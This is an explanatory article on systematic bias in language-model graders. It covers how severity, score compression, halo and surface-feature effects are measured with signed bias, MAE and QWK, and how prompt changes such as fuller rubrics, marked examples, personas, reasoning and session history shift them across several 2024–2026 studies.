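# Prompting against systematic grading bias in language models: what it corrects and what remains

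## How language models grade and what makes an error systematic

Systematic grading bias is the part of a marker's error that repeats in the same direction, such as scoring every essay ten marks too low or giving every long answer a few extra marks. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do a good deal of marking. A person gives the model a piece of work and instructions, and the model returns a score. A model in this role is a grader, and its prompt is everything it receives, including the work itself. Rewriting the prompt takes little effort, so it is a natural first thing to try when a grader's scores look wrong.

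Schools and universities use graders to mark student work. Researchers and companies use them to compare AI models by scoring the models' answers; *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes such graders as "evaluation infrastructure". Developers also turn a grader's scores into rewards during training, which makes the model in training more likely to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The harm a bias does depends on how the grader is used. A grader that takes ten marks off everything can fail a student who should have passed, but it does not affect a comparison between two models, since both lose ten. A grader that gives extra marks for length also distorts the comparison, and using it in training produces a model that writes longer answers.

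### One grading call

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, ran many language model graders on the work of 570 students who took a university computer vision exam. For each exam question, the prompt contained the question, its rubric (the list of what earns marks), a reference solution, the student's code, general guidelines and a breakdown of every item that could earn marks. It also set the tone with the line "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The grader returned a score, any bonus marks and a written reason. The prompts were about 22,000 characters long, and half to two thirds of that was reference material common to all students.

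Each call covered one student's answer to one exam question. A model grading this way cannot look back at earlier answers and adjust, as a teacher with a pile of scripts can, so its standard for a 50 or a 70 has to come from the prompt or from its training.

Prompts can be much shorter. In one condition of *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), the instructions contained little more than "You are an expert essay grader", the names of the qualities to score and the ends of the scale. The checklist in *LLJ Cards* (2026), meant for people who document their graders, divides a prompt into a role, instructions, criteria and their definitions, references, the input and the output. Someone might change the wording of any of these parts.

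Instead of scoring each answer, a grader can be prompted to choose the better of two. Harshness that affects both answers equally then cancels out, but the order in which they are shown can sway the result. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, analyse both formats within one statistical framework, treating scores as ordered outcomes and preferences as binary ones. Among human markers, the choice of format seems to matter little for ranking. A study summarised by Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, in *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* found that ordinary marking, paired comparison and placing scripts in order produced very similar rank orders. But a rank order does not determine who passed, and a student usually needs a mark.

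### The parts of a score

One can write the score that a grader gives to a piece of work as a sum:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{grader score} = {} & \text{offset} + \text{slope} \times \text{quality} \\
& + \text{effect of irrelevant features} \\
& + \text{effect of group} + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}
$$

Quality here means the mark that the work deserves. A perfect grader would have an offset of 0, a slope of 1 and nothing in the remaining terms. Each departure from that has a name:

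- The offset is severity, a tendency to score everything lower than the work deserves (or higher, if the grader is lenient).
- A slope below 1 is score compression: weak work gains marks and strong work loses them.
- The effect of irrelevant features is surface-feature bias, where scores move with length, formatting, tone, citations or order although quality has not changed.
- The effect of group is group bias, meaning different scores for equally good work from different groups of writers.
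- Noise is random error, which has no consistent direction.

Halo occurs when a grader's overall impression of an essay affects the scores for criteria that should be judged separately. It can appear only when there is more than one criterion. For example, an essay with a strong argument also gets higher marks for grammar. In the equation for the grammar score, the strength of the argument is an irrelevant feature.

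Compression can make the offset a misleading measure of severity. With a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 32.5, an essay that deserves 50 gets 57.5, one that deserves 65 gets 65, and one that deserves 80 gets 72.5. Despite the large offset, this grader is neither harsh nor generous on average over essays centred on 65. When the slope is not 1, it is therefore safer to judge severity by the grader's error on essays near the middle of the set than by the offset alone.

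The equation simplifies the kind of model that Dubois and colleagues fit, which adds up effects for who did the grading, how long the answer was and which model wrote it, among other things. Real scores are also whole numbers within a fixed range. Statisticians handle this by assuming that the grader forms a continuous impression and divides it into bands. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out one version, in which the impression equals true quality plus noise and the score depends on which band the impression falls into. These additions don't change what the equation's terms mean.

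### Why repetition removes only the noise

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so the same prompt can return a grade of 61 on one call and 64 on the next. If a teacher averages the grades from twenty calls, these random differences largely cancel, but a systematic offset remains because it affects every call.

Scores vary less between repeated calls than one might expect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Differences between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the variance in the scores, and differences in overall severity between the models made up 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from particular models being harsher or more lenient than usual on particular essays. This last share does not fit neatly into the equation. It has no general direction, so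 it belongs with the noise, but it recurs on every call, so averaging calls does not remove it.

A single call was enough for nine of the twelve graders to reach the conventional dependability threshold of 0.80, which here measures how consistently a grader repeats its own scores. But on a separate set of English essays, even the best grader's typical error was larger than the gap between two trained human markers on three of four tasks. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, changed average severity by at most 9 points on the 1,000-point Brazilian scale.

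Other consistency statistics have a similar problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers built so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance. The model erred on the generous side, giving credit for 10.4% of the points that were absent and denying it for only 0.1% of those present. Yet a standard coefficient of internal consistency was almost the same for the model's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523), so nobody could have detected the errors from the model's coefficient alone.

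### Measuring the error

Measuring bias therefore requires something to compare the grader's scores with. This is usually a human reference score, either one person's mark or the average of several people's. Four measures of bias are common.

Signed bias is the average of the grader's score minus the human reference score. A negative value means the grader is harsh on average, and a positive value means it is generous. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring direction. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a straight line. Raising or lowering every score in one set by the same number of marks does not change the correlation.

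Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a measure of agreement for ordered scores:

$$
\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between paired scores}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}
$$

The denominator is the average squared difference across all pairings of a human score with a grader score, whichever essays they came from. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring makes one large disagreement count more than several small ones.

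The correction for chance matters when most work gets the same verdict. If 95 answers in 100 are acceptable, a grader that passes everything agrees with the humans 95% of the time without detecting any of the unacceptable answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports real cases like this, where raw agreement is high but chance-corrected coefficients are near zero or negative.

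An example with four essays shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose human markers give the essays 50, 60, 70 and 80. Graders A and B are invented, and grader C is the compressed one from above, with a slope of 0.5.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Essay with human mark 50 | 52 | 42 | 57.5 |
| Essay with human mark 60 | 58 | 48 | 62.5 |
| Essay with human mark 70 | 71 | 61 | 67.5 |
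| Essay with human mark 80 | 79 | 69 | 72.5 |
| Signed bias | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| MAE | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| QWK | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

B gives every essay ten marks fewer than A does. Their marks correlate equally well with the humans' marks, so correlation gives no reason to prefer A. But with a pass mark of 50, B fails two essays that the humans passed.

QWK does fall for B, from 0.99 to 0.70, but it doesn't show whether B is too harsh or too generous. A grader ten marks more generous than A would also score 0.70, with the same MAE of 10. Grader C has a perfect correlation and no signed bias, yet it scores the best essay 7.5 marks too low and the worst 7.5 marks too high.

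These patterns also appear in real grading studies. The twelve graders in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. On the computer vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that one model had a similar MAE under a lenient and a strict instruction, but its signed bias was +4.01 marks out of 35 under the lenient instruction and −5.44 under the strict one. Kucia and colleagues report a grader whose signed bias for essay content was only 0.02 on a five-point scale, although its MAE was 0.72, because its high and low errors cancelled. Its scores were also less spread out than the human ones. A signed bias near zero therefore indicates very little beyond a small average offset.

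### Human markers, and the trouble with using them as the standard

Most of these ideas come from psychologists who studied how people rate other people, long before language models existed. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces their history. In 1920, Edward Thorndike described halo as a rater's tendency to think of someone as generally good or generally inferior. In 1922, Kingsbury wrote about high and low raters and about a "fear of making distinctions", the forerunner of central tendency, in which a rater keeps to the middle of the scale. The word "lenient" appeared in this literature in 1929 and "severe" in 1931.

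Saal and colleagues also found confusion in the field about how to measure rating errors. The most common test for severity compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale, which only makes sense if the average person being rated belongs at the midpoint. They wanted to distinguish central tendency from restriction of range, where ratings cluster anywhere on the scale. Score compression is closer to restriction of range, because a grader's marks can cluster around 75 as easily as around 50.

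By 2017, the standard list of rater effects also included being harsher or milder toward particular groups of examinees (Eckes, *Rater effects*). Eckes also warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. For example, two markers may agree perfectly when both are ten marks too harsh.

Human marks are an imperfect standard of truth because markers disagree. In its 2018 report *Marking consistency metrics*, Ofqual put the probability of a candidate receiving the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would give, at 0.96 for a mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since an essay can deserve more than one mark. On the computer vision exam, two humans marking the same script differed by 2.61 marks out of 35 on average, with averages for individual pairs ranging from 0.85 to 3.55. The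 best automated grader came within 1.64 marks of the pair's average. Habibullah and colleagues point out that comparing these gaps favours the grader, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their noise.

Human markers make systematic errors too. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found that human markers tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes, which suggests that they often overlooked parts of the rubric. A grader that applied the whole rubric would look harsh by comparison. Averaging several people's marks does not solve the problem, because, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) notes, comparing a grader with a pooled label assumes that each item has a single true rating.

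Even purely random error in the human marks makes an accurate grader appear to compress its scores. By chance, some of the essays with the lowest human marks received less than they deserved, and some with the highest received more. An accurate grader will score the first group higher than the human did and the second group lower, so the slope of its scores against the human marks falls below 1. Sunkavalli warns about this and checks for it by sorting essays on one human's marks and measuring the grader against another's.

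A signed bias of −3 means that the model grades three marks below these particular humans, and whether that is an error depends on how far we trust them. Assuming we do, averaging more calls will remove most of the random noise, but the offset, the slope and the effects of irrelevant features and group will remain on every call. An instruction to "be less harsh" is meant to change the offset, but it may also change the slope. The remaining question is which of these terms a change of wording can affect.

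## The prompt changes people use against grading bias

Nine kinds of prompt change recur in work on graders. For each, the table gives an invented but typical wording, the reason it might help, and the term of the error equation it could change.

| Change | Sample wording | Why it might help | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller criteria | "A 4 for organisation has a clear order of ideas with at most one lapse." | The grader applies the course's standard, not its own | Offset, slope |
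| Reference solution | "Compare the answer with this solution." | Omissions become easier to spot | Offset |
| Marked examples | "This essay received 58 because..." | The grader can see where marks fall | Offset, slope |
| Persona | "You are a fair and generous examiner." | It shifts the general standard | Offset |
| Usual spread of marks | "About 20% of essays get 70 or more, and 10% get less than 50." | The grader knows how common high and low marks are | Offset, slope |
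| Reasoning before the score | "List strengths and weaknesses, then give a score." | The score depends less on a first impression | Irrelevant features, noise |
| One criterion at a time | "Score the grammar only." | One overall impression has less chance to spread | Irrelevant features (halo) |
| Bias warning | "Do not give extra marks for length." | The grader discounts the named feature | Irrelevant features, group |
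| Self-critique | "Check your score for bias and revise it if necessary." | A second look catches what the first missed | Irrelevant features, group |

The last column shows only what one would expect from the wording. In practice, a sentence about severity might not change the offset, or it might change the slope.

One prompt can contain all nine changes. Two of them, scoring one criterion at a time and self-critique, can also be done through extra calls to the model. Teachers can make other changes to the procedure without changing the prompt's wording, such as showing two answers in both orders, averaging several calls, or starting a fresh session for each student. They can also correct scores afterwards. If the model grades an anchor set (a fixed set of work that humans have already marked) four marks too low, the teacher can add four marks to everything it grades, which corrects the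 students' marks without changing how the model grades.

### Criteria and reference solutions

One can find out what a part of a prompt contributes by removing it and grading the same work again. Habibullah and colleagues did this with their 35-point computer vision exam, using Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model.

| Prompt | MAE | Signed bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full prompt | 3.34 | −1.78 |
| Without the reference solution | 4.13 | +3.30 |
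| Without the guidelines | 3.34 | −1.42 |
| Without the breakdown of marks | 3.22 | −1.45 |
| Full prompt, with the model's reasoning mode on | 2.05 | −0.15 |

Without the reference solution, the grader went from slightly harsh to generous. The average score rose by about five marks, although MAE rose by only 0.79. Incomplete code may look complete when the grader has nothing to compare it with, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

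Removing the guidelines or the breakdown changed MAE by at most 0.12. They may still be useful, because the prompt still contained the rubric, which covers some of the same ground. Removing one of two overlapping parts can have little effect even when removing both would have a large one.

Other models reacted differently. On the first 100 students, Gemini 3 Flash had an MAE of 1.23 with the full prompt, 1.63 without the solution and 1.60 without the guidelines. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with downloadable weights, graded very harshly with the full prompt, and removing the solution reduced its MAE by 3.12 marks. According to its written reasons, it often penalised students for harmless departures from the solution, such as different variable names. But on a second exam, in machine learning, removing the solution changed its MAE by only 0.16. A reference solution can help a grader notice real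 mistakes, but it can also lead the grader to penalise other correct answers.

Results for fuller criteria are just as mixed. Kucia and colleagues tested five models with both their short prompt and one containing the full rubric. On essays that needed a single overall score, the full rubric made all five models less harsh. For example, the signed bias of Llama 3.1 70B went from −0.39 to −0.05 on a six-point scale. On essays by learners of English that needed three scores, the full rubric made all five harsher. On a third collection, with six scores per essay, two models became harsher and three slightly less harsh. These collections also differ in their students and rubrics, so the number of scores may not explain the different results.

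*Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) reports that removing detailed criteria reduced the error in marking essays for IELTS, an international English test, from an MAE of 0.965 to 0.862. Yet in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing a detailed rubric with a generic one lowered QWK from 0.638 to 0.561 on one set of school essays. One guess is that models learned the published IELTS criteria in training, which is less likely for a teacher's new rubric.

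### Marked examples

A marked example shows the grader what work at a given mark looks like instead of describing it. In the same interview-scoring paper, removing three marked examples from the prompt reduced QWK from 0.663 to 0.503 on another set of school essays. Habibullah and colleagues added two worked examples per exam question, which reduced Flash-Lite's MAE from 3.34 to 3.03 and changed its signed bias from −1.78 to +1.09. Gemini 3 Flash, not people, had scored those examples, so they reflected another model's marking standard.

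Adding many examples does not necessarily solve the problem. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes a test on clinical images in which the prompt contained 30 scored examples, five for each score level. The models' scores still bunched towards the middle.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) compares choosing the prompt's examples at random with choosing those most similar to the answer being graded. One weakness of choosing by similarity is that the most similar answers may all have the same mark, so they don't show where the next mark begins.

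Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, address this with a system called GUIDE, which looks for pairs of answers that resemble each other but received different marks. It works in rounds:

1. GUIDE starts with a pool of human-marked answers and proposes sets of 4 to 16 examples. It changes a promising set by adding or swapping in an answer that resembles one already there but is one mark higher or lower.
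2. A statistical model predicts which sets are worth trying, and the grader uses those sets to score answers that are not in the pool.
3. A language model writes new reasons for the examples' marks, following instructions such as "Explain why this deserves a 1 (not a 0 or 2)."

After five rounds, the best set of examples becomes a fixed part of the prompt. On teachers' answers about mathematics teaching, scored from 0 to 2, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.59 with unoptimised examples and 0.71 with GUIDE. The share of answers graded exactly one mark off fell from 37% to 28%. On chemistry answers, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80.

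More than half of this gain can be achieved by searching for good sets of examples without considering grade boundaries. BRIDGE, an earlier method that does this, reached 0.66 and 0.76 on the same two collections. The remaining difference amounts to one or two answers on each task, since the test sets held only about 33 to 47 answers. The study measured accuracy, QWK and the size of errors, none of which shows whether the grader was still harsh or generous.

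### Letting a model rewrite its guidelines

*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024) presents GradeOpt, which changes the instructions instead of the examples. One copy of GPT-4o grades a batch of human-marked answers. A second copy receives some of the answers the first got wrong and explains the mistakes. A third uses those explanations to add, edit or delete extra grading rules, without changing the experts' question and rubric. GradeOpt keeps the versions of the instructions that perform best on separate validation answers and repeats the process.

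The rules GradeOpt adds can be very specific. One teacher had written that two proportions were equal because they involved "the same time and the same angle of the sun". The grader gave this answer 1 point and the human marker gave it 2, so GradeOpt added a rule to give such answers a 2 even without specific evidence from the student's work. If the human marker had been too generous, the rule would have made the grader too generous as well.

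The rewritten guidelines beat the experts' guidelines on test answers from the original collection for all eight questions about teaching mathematics. The researchers then tried two of those questions on a new national sample of teachers. The table shows accuracy.

| Guidelines | Question 1, original sample | Question 1, national sample | Question 2, original sample | Question 2, national sample |
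|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts' version | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Rewritten by GradeOpt | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Rewriting still helped, but by less than half as much as on the original sample. The system's rules had partly fitted the answers they came from. For the first question, adapting the rules using 100 newly marked answers from the national sample raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78.

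### Instructions about standards and bias

Personas, information on usual marks, bias warnings and self-critique need few or no marked answers, which explains much of their appeal. Even a short "strict" persona stopped some of Habibullah and colleagues' graders from awarding any marks. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), telling graders the usual spread of marks helped two of three models, but an added bias warning improved none.

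One prompt change is to warn graders directly against bias. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told graders "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English", but informal essays still lost marks. Self-critique looks better in *Aligning AI and Human Judgment* (Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues, 2026). A prompt to score, check and revise came closest to human marks on 100 essays, though the article gives no figures.

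### Reasoning first, and one criterion at a time

A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the reasons a prompt asks for can affect the score only if they come before it. The sample prompt in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) has a field for brief reasoning, and the paper reports that accuracy rose as the models reasoned more.

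Many models also have a reasoning mode, a setting rather than a change of wording, in which they work through a problem before replying. Turning it on gave Flash-Lite by far the largest improvement in the first experiment above. It gave Gemini 3 Flash no visible benefit. Its MAE was 1.39 with reasoning and 1.23 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Scoring each criterion in its own call goes further than asking the grader to consider the criteria separately, because the call doesn't include the scores for the other criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs for this reason, and Sunkavalli found that they halved the halo effect.

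However, separate calls do not make up for a bad instruction. Habibullah and colleagues tried them on four models whose grading had broken down under a prompt that forbade partial credit in some cases. They made 11 to 16 calls per exam question, one for each row of the rubric. Every call still included the instruction, and only one model returned to a usable range. The researchers also used a third call to settle disagreements between the strict prompt's grade and a neutral prompt's. This brought all four models back to roughly where the neutral prompt alone had put them, but at three times the cost, so deleting the harmful sentences would have been simpler.

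### Order, repetition and session history

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* randomly shuffles the two answers in paired comparisons to deal with the effect of order. Over many comparisons, shuffling stops the bias from favouring one side, but any single comparison can still be wrong because of the order. Running each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on the order, but requires twice as many calls.

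Averaging several calls removes only noise, and it may not beat a single call at temperature zero. Flash-Lite had an MAE of 3.38 at temperature zero, compared with 3.51 and 3.60 for the averages of five calls at higher temperatures.

Session history matters mostly to a teacher who pastes one report after another into the same chat, because earlier reports and their marks become part of the prompt for the next student. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* with 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded the reports independently, then in one session in alphabetical order of file name, then in another in reverse order. They ran each condition three times and averaged the scores.

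Grades with history differed significantly from independent grades in both orders (p < 0.001). The students' relative standing changed too. On a consistency measure where 1 is perfect, independent and alphabetical grading agreed at 0.37, and the two orders agreed with each other at 0.53. Repeated independent runs of the same model, on the full set of 180 reports, agreed at 0.67 or better. A student's position in the queue therefore affected the grade, even though it has nothing to do with the quality of the report.

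The evidence that chat history makes the grades *worse* is weaker. Zhou and colleagues checked what share of the reports with low human grades appeared in the model's bottom fifth. It was 41.7% with independent grading, 33.3% in alphabetical order and 25% in reverse, which is consistent with five, four and three reports out of twelve. Still, starting a fresh session takes almost no effort, and they recommend doing so for each batch. Using a fresh session for each student removes the effect entirely.

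### When a bias counts as corrected

If a new prompt moves a grader's signed bias from −5 to 0, that figure alone is not enough to tell whether the correction is real.

The improvement has to appear on work that wasn't used to choose the prompt. If someone tries many prompts on the same essays and keeps the best one, its score will be partly luck. Corsi and colleagues therefore chose their prompts on 20% of the assignments and tested them on the other 80%. GradeOpt's weaker results on the national sample suggest that even this test may be too easy if the prompt will be used to grade students from somewhere else.

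Accuracy, measured by MAE and QWK, must also be at least as good as it was before the change. A grader that gave every essay the average human mark would be useless, even though it would have no signed bias.

The new prompt may also have added a second error that cancels the first on average. Suppose a grader takes five marks off every essay. The teacher adds "reward thorough answers" to the prompt, and the grader gives ten extra marks to long essays and none to short ones. If half the essays are long, the signed bias is zero, but every essay is still five marks out, with long ones too high and short ones too low. The original error was less of a problem because it didn't change the ranking and the teacher could have fixed it by adding five marks to every essay.

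MAE would expose that case, because it stays at 5, but not every case. A lenient persona reduced GPT-5.4's MAE from 4.69 to 2.69 on the computer vision exam by offsetting its harshness, which Habibullah and colleagues call "calibration masquerading as robustness". On the machine learning exam, the same persona raised the MAE from 4.30 to 8.30.

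## Marks that are too harsh or too generous overall

Severity, the offset in the error equation, looks like the easiest error to fix with a prompt instruction such as "be more lenient".

### How far graders differ

Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the scores. Pre-registration like this stops a researcher from picking the analysis that gives the most striking result. The twelve graders, models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, then scored the 977 essays that Brazilian students had written in Portuguese to practise for ENEM, the national exam. Each essay received five scores, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each marked. The twelfth model's provider had withdrawn it before this stage. The calls cost about $460 in total.

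On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points too generous on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh. The gap between them is 219 points, an average of 44 on each of the five scores, which is more than one step on the scale. The table shows the signed bias of six of the twelve models as a percentage of the scale.

| Grader | Signed bias, Portuguese | Correlation, Portuguese | Signed bias, English |
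|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0% | 0.50 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3% | 0.50 | −11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6% | 0.51 | −21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7% | 0.52 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7% | 0.56 | −17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9% | 0.53 | −18.4% |

Someone choosing a grader by correlation would slightly prefer Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the twelve, to Llama 3.3 70B, the only generous one.

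On the English essays, all eleven models were harsher than the humans. The two trained markers differed from each other by only about 1% of the scale. The range across eleven graders will naturally be wider than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among trained markers.

These offsets would cause many students to fail. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite. On one set of English essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, 66% of all essays passed on one trained marker's marks but failed on the median model's. The equivalent figure for the other trained marker was 4%.

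The size of the offset on the Portuguese essays depends on human marks of uncertain quality. The marks come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who marked what. If those markers were generous, every model looks harsher than it is. The 219-point gap is unaffected, because a different human standard would shift the offsets of all twelve graders by the same amount. Sunkavalli also capped replies at 100 tokens (well under a hundred words), which left no room for reasoning before the score, so the same models might be more or less severe when they reason first.

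A model's severity can vary from one set of essays to another. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly generous to Portuguese essays but marked English ones too low by 19% of the scale. The wording of the rubric can also affect which graders are harshest. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the graders from most generous to harshest barely changed, with a rank agreement of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with an agreement of 0.56.

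### Why another study found generous marks

A Times Higher Education article from the same month, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), appears to report the opposite. It covers *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), who had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university. The models scored each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these scores into a mark out of 100 using the course's weights. The human marks averaged 66.1.

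Each model marked the essays under four conditions, which makes eight averages, and seven of the eight were above the human one. But the amount varied a great deal:

- With only the rubric and no other essays in the chat, GPT-4o averaged 1.2 marks above the humans, which could be chance, and GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 marks below them.
- With only the rubric but all the essays in one chat, GPT-4o was 7.1 marks too generous and GPT-5.1 Instant 7.3.
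- When the researchers also gave the models human marks, with or without written feedback, the averages were between about 2 and 5 marks too high.

GPT-5.1 Instant shifted by almost 11 marks, from harsh to generous, when it graded the essays in the same chat. Kay and colleagues speculate that the models recalibrated as they graded, but they did not analyse whether later essays received higher marks.

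Sunkavalli's graders scored each essay in a separate call. The closest condition in the bioscience study had no other essays in the chat, and there one model was harsh and the other was about right. Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when the set-ups match, and other differences can easily account for the rest. The studies used different models. Signed bias also depends on the human markers used for comparison, and a single academic marked each bioscience essay. The mix of essays matters too, because a grader that bunches its scores in the middle will look generous on a weak set of essays and harsh on a strong one.

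Offsets on individual criteria can also be large when the average offset is near zero. In the condition where GPT-4o's overall mark was only 1.2 too high, its marks for presentation were 8 too low.

### What a fuller rubric does to severity

When Kucia and colleagues replaced their short prompt with the full rubric, which gives the course's actual standard, only some of the marks became less harsh. The table covers all five models, three Llama models from Meta and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. Each cell shows the signed bias with the short prompt and then with the full rubric. The overall score runs from 1 to 6 and the other scores from 1 to 5.

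| Model | One overall score | Three scores | Six scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 → −0.44 | −0.64 → −0.85 | −1.04 → −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 → −0.05 | −0.19 → −0.34 | −0.66 → −0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 → −0.34 | −0.39 → −0.60 | −1.06 → −1.04 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.45 → −1.11 | −1.11 → −1.29 | −1.39 → −1.27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −1.47 → −0.68 | −1.33 → −1.49 | −1.57 → −1.49 |

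All thirty values are negative. The full rubric changed the single overall score by as much as 0.79 points, but changed the scores on the other essays by at most 0.21. For those essays, the choice of model mattered much more. With the short prompt and three scores, the harshest model was 1.14 points below the least harsh. The larger Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, was harsher than the 70-billion-parameter one in every column.

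Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric with several criteria gives the model too many constraints at once, which leads it to mark strictly. Sunkavalli ran a cleaner test of whether the number of scores matters, in which eleven models gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five. This made some models harsher and others more generous, by up to 0.79 standard deviations. The number of scores therefore seems to affect severity, but not in the same direction for every model.

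The harshest marks were for grammar and for conventions such as punctuation. On the six-score essays, with the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B marked cohesion only 0.12 points too low, but grammar 1.04 points too low and conventions 1.05, about a quarter of the whole scale. Only 7% of its grammar scores matched the human score exactly. Adding the full rubric barely helped, as grammar was still 0.95 points too low and conventions 1.03. The rubric mostly made the model harsher on criteria where it had been closer to the humans, such as cohesion, which it now marked 0.55 points too low.

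People learning English wrote these essays. Human markers may overlook a wrong verb ending when the meaning is clear, and they often adjust their expectations to a writer's age and background. The prompts did not include these details about individual writers, and Kucia and colleagues suspect that the models compared the learners with an idealised native speaker. If so, adding a sentence about who the writers are might help more than a longer rubric, but the study did not test this.

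### Telling a grader to be strict

A prompt can address severity directly by giving the model a persona. Habibullah and colleagues tried several personas on their 35-point computer vision exam. A lenient one raised the average mark given by each of the 16 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that received it. The increase ranged from 0.1 marks for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to 10.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from about five marks too harsh to about five too generous.

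The strict persona did much more damage. It replaced the neutral line about a "strict but fair" teaching assistant with three sentences. They told the grader:

- that it was a harsh teaching assistant;
- to give the lowest score it could defend to any task that was incomplete, had bugs or departed from the rubric;
- never to give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly.

The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including a breakdown of marks for parts of a task. The graders also could not check whether the code for a task ran, because the researchers executed none of the 570 students' code and removed its saved output from the prompt.

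Habibullah and colleagues set the limit for usable grading at an MAE of 8 marks, about three times the average difference between two human markers. All 17 open-weight models they tested were within this limit with the neutral line, but 14 exceeded it with the strict persona. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B then gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 marks, compared with a human average of about 26. Mistral had graded fairly well with the neutral line, with an MAE of 3.66.

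Larger models were not reliably safer. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, and its MAE rose from 5.66 to 21.02. The two largest models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed within the limit, but the test included no models of that size from other families, so size may not be the reason.

The researchers then tested parts of the persona separately. Replacing "strict" with "harsh" in the neutral line changed the MAE by less than one mark on each of five models. Mistral still had an MAE of 25.05 when the prompt called the grader "fair" but kept the two sentences about withholding credit. For three models, the researchers also tested each of those sentences on its own, and the table shows the MAE.

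| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral line | 7.31 | 3.66 | 7.49 |
| Harsh role only | 8.46 | 5.62 | 9.37 |
| Harsh role, lowest defensible score | 23.45 | 10.33 | 15.55 |
| Harsh role, no partial credit | 26.04 | 26.04 | 12.92 |
| Harsh role, both sentences | 26.04 | 26.03 | 20.26 |

The harsh role lowered the marks each model gave by less than two. Forbidding partial credit was enough on its own to make Llama and Mistral stop awarding marks, while Qwen reacted more to the sentence about the lowest defensible score. Personas that asked for rigorous or exacting marking without either sentence were much less harmful, and each pushed only two of 13 open-weight models past the limit. A teacher can therefore probably ask for high standards, provided the prompt doesn't tell the grader to withhold credit.

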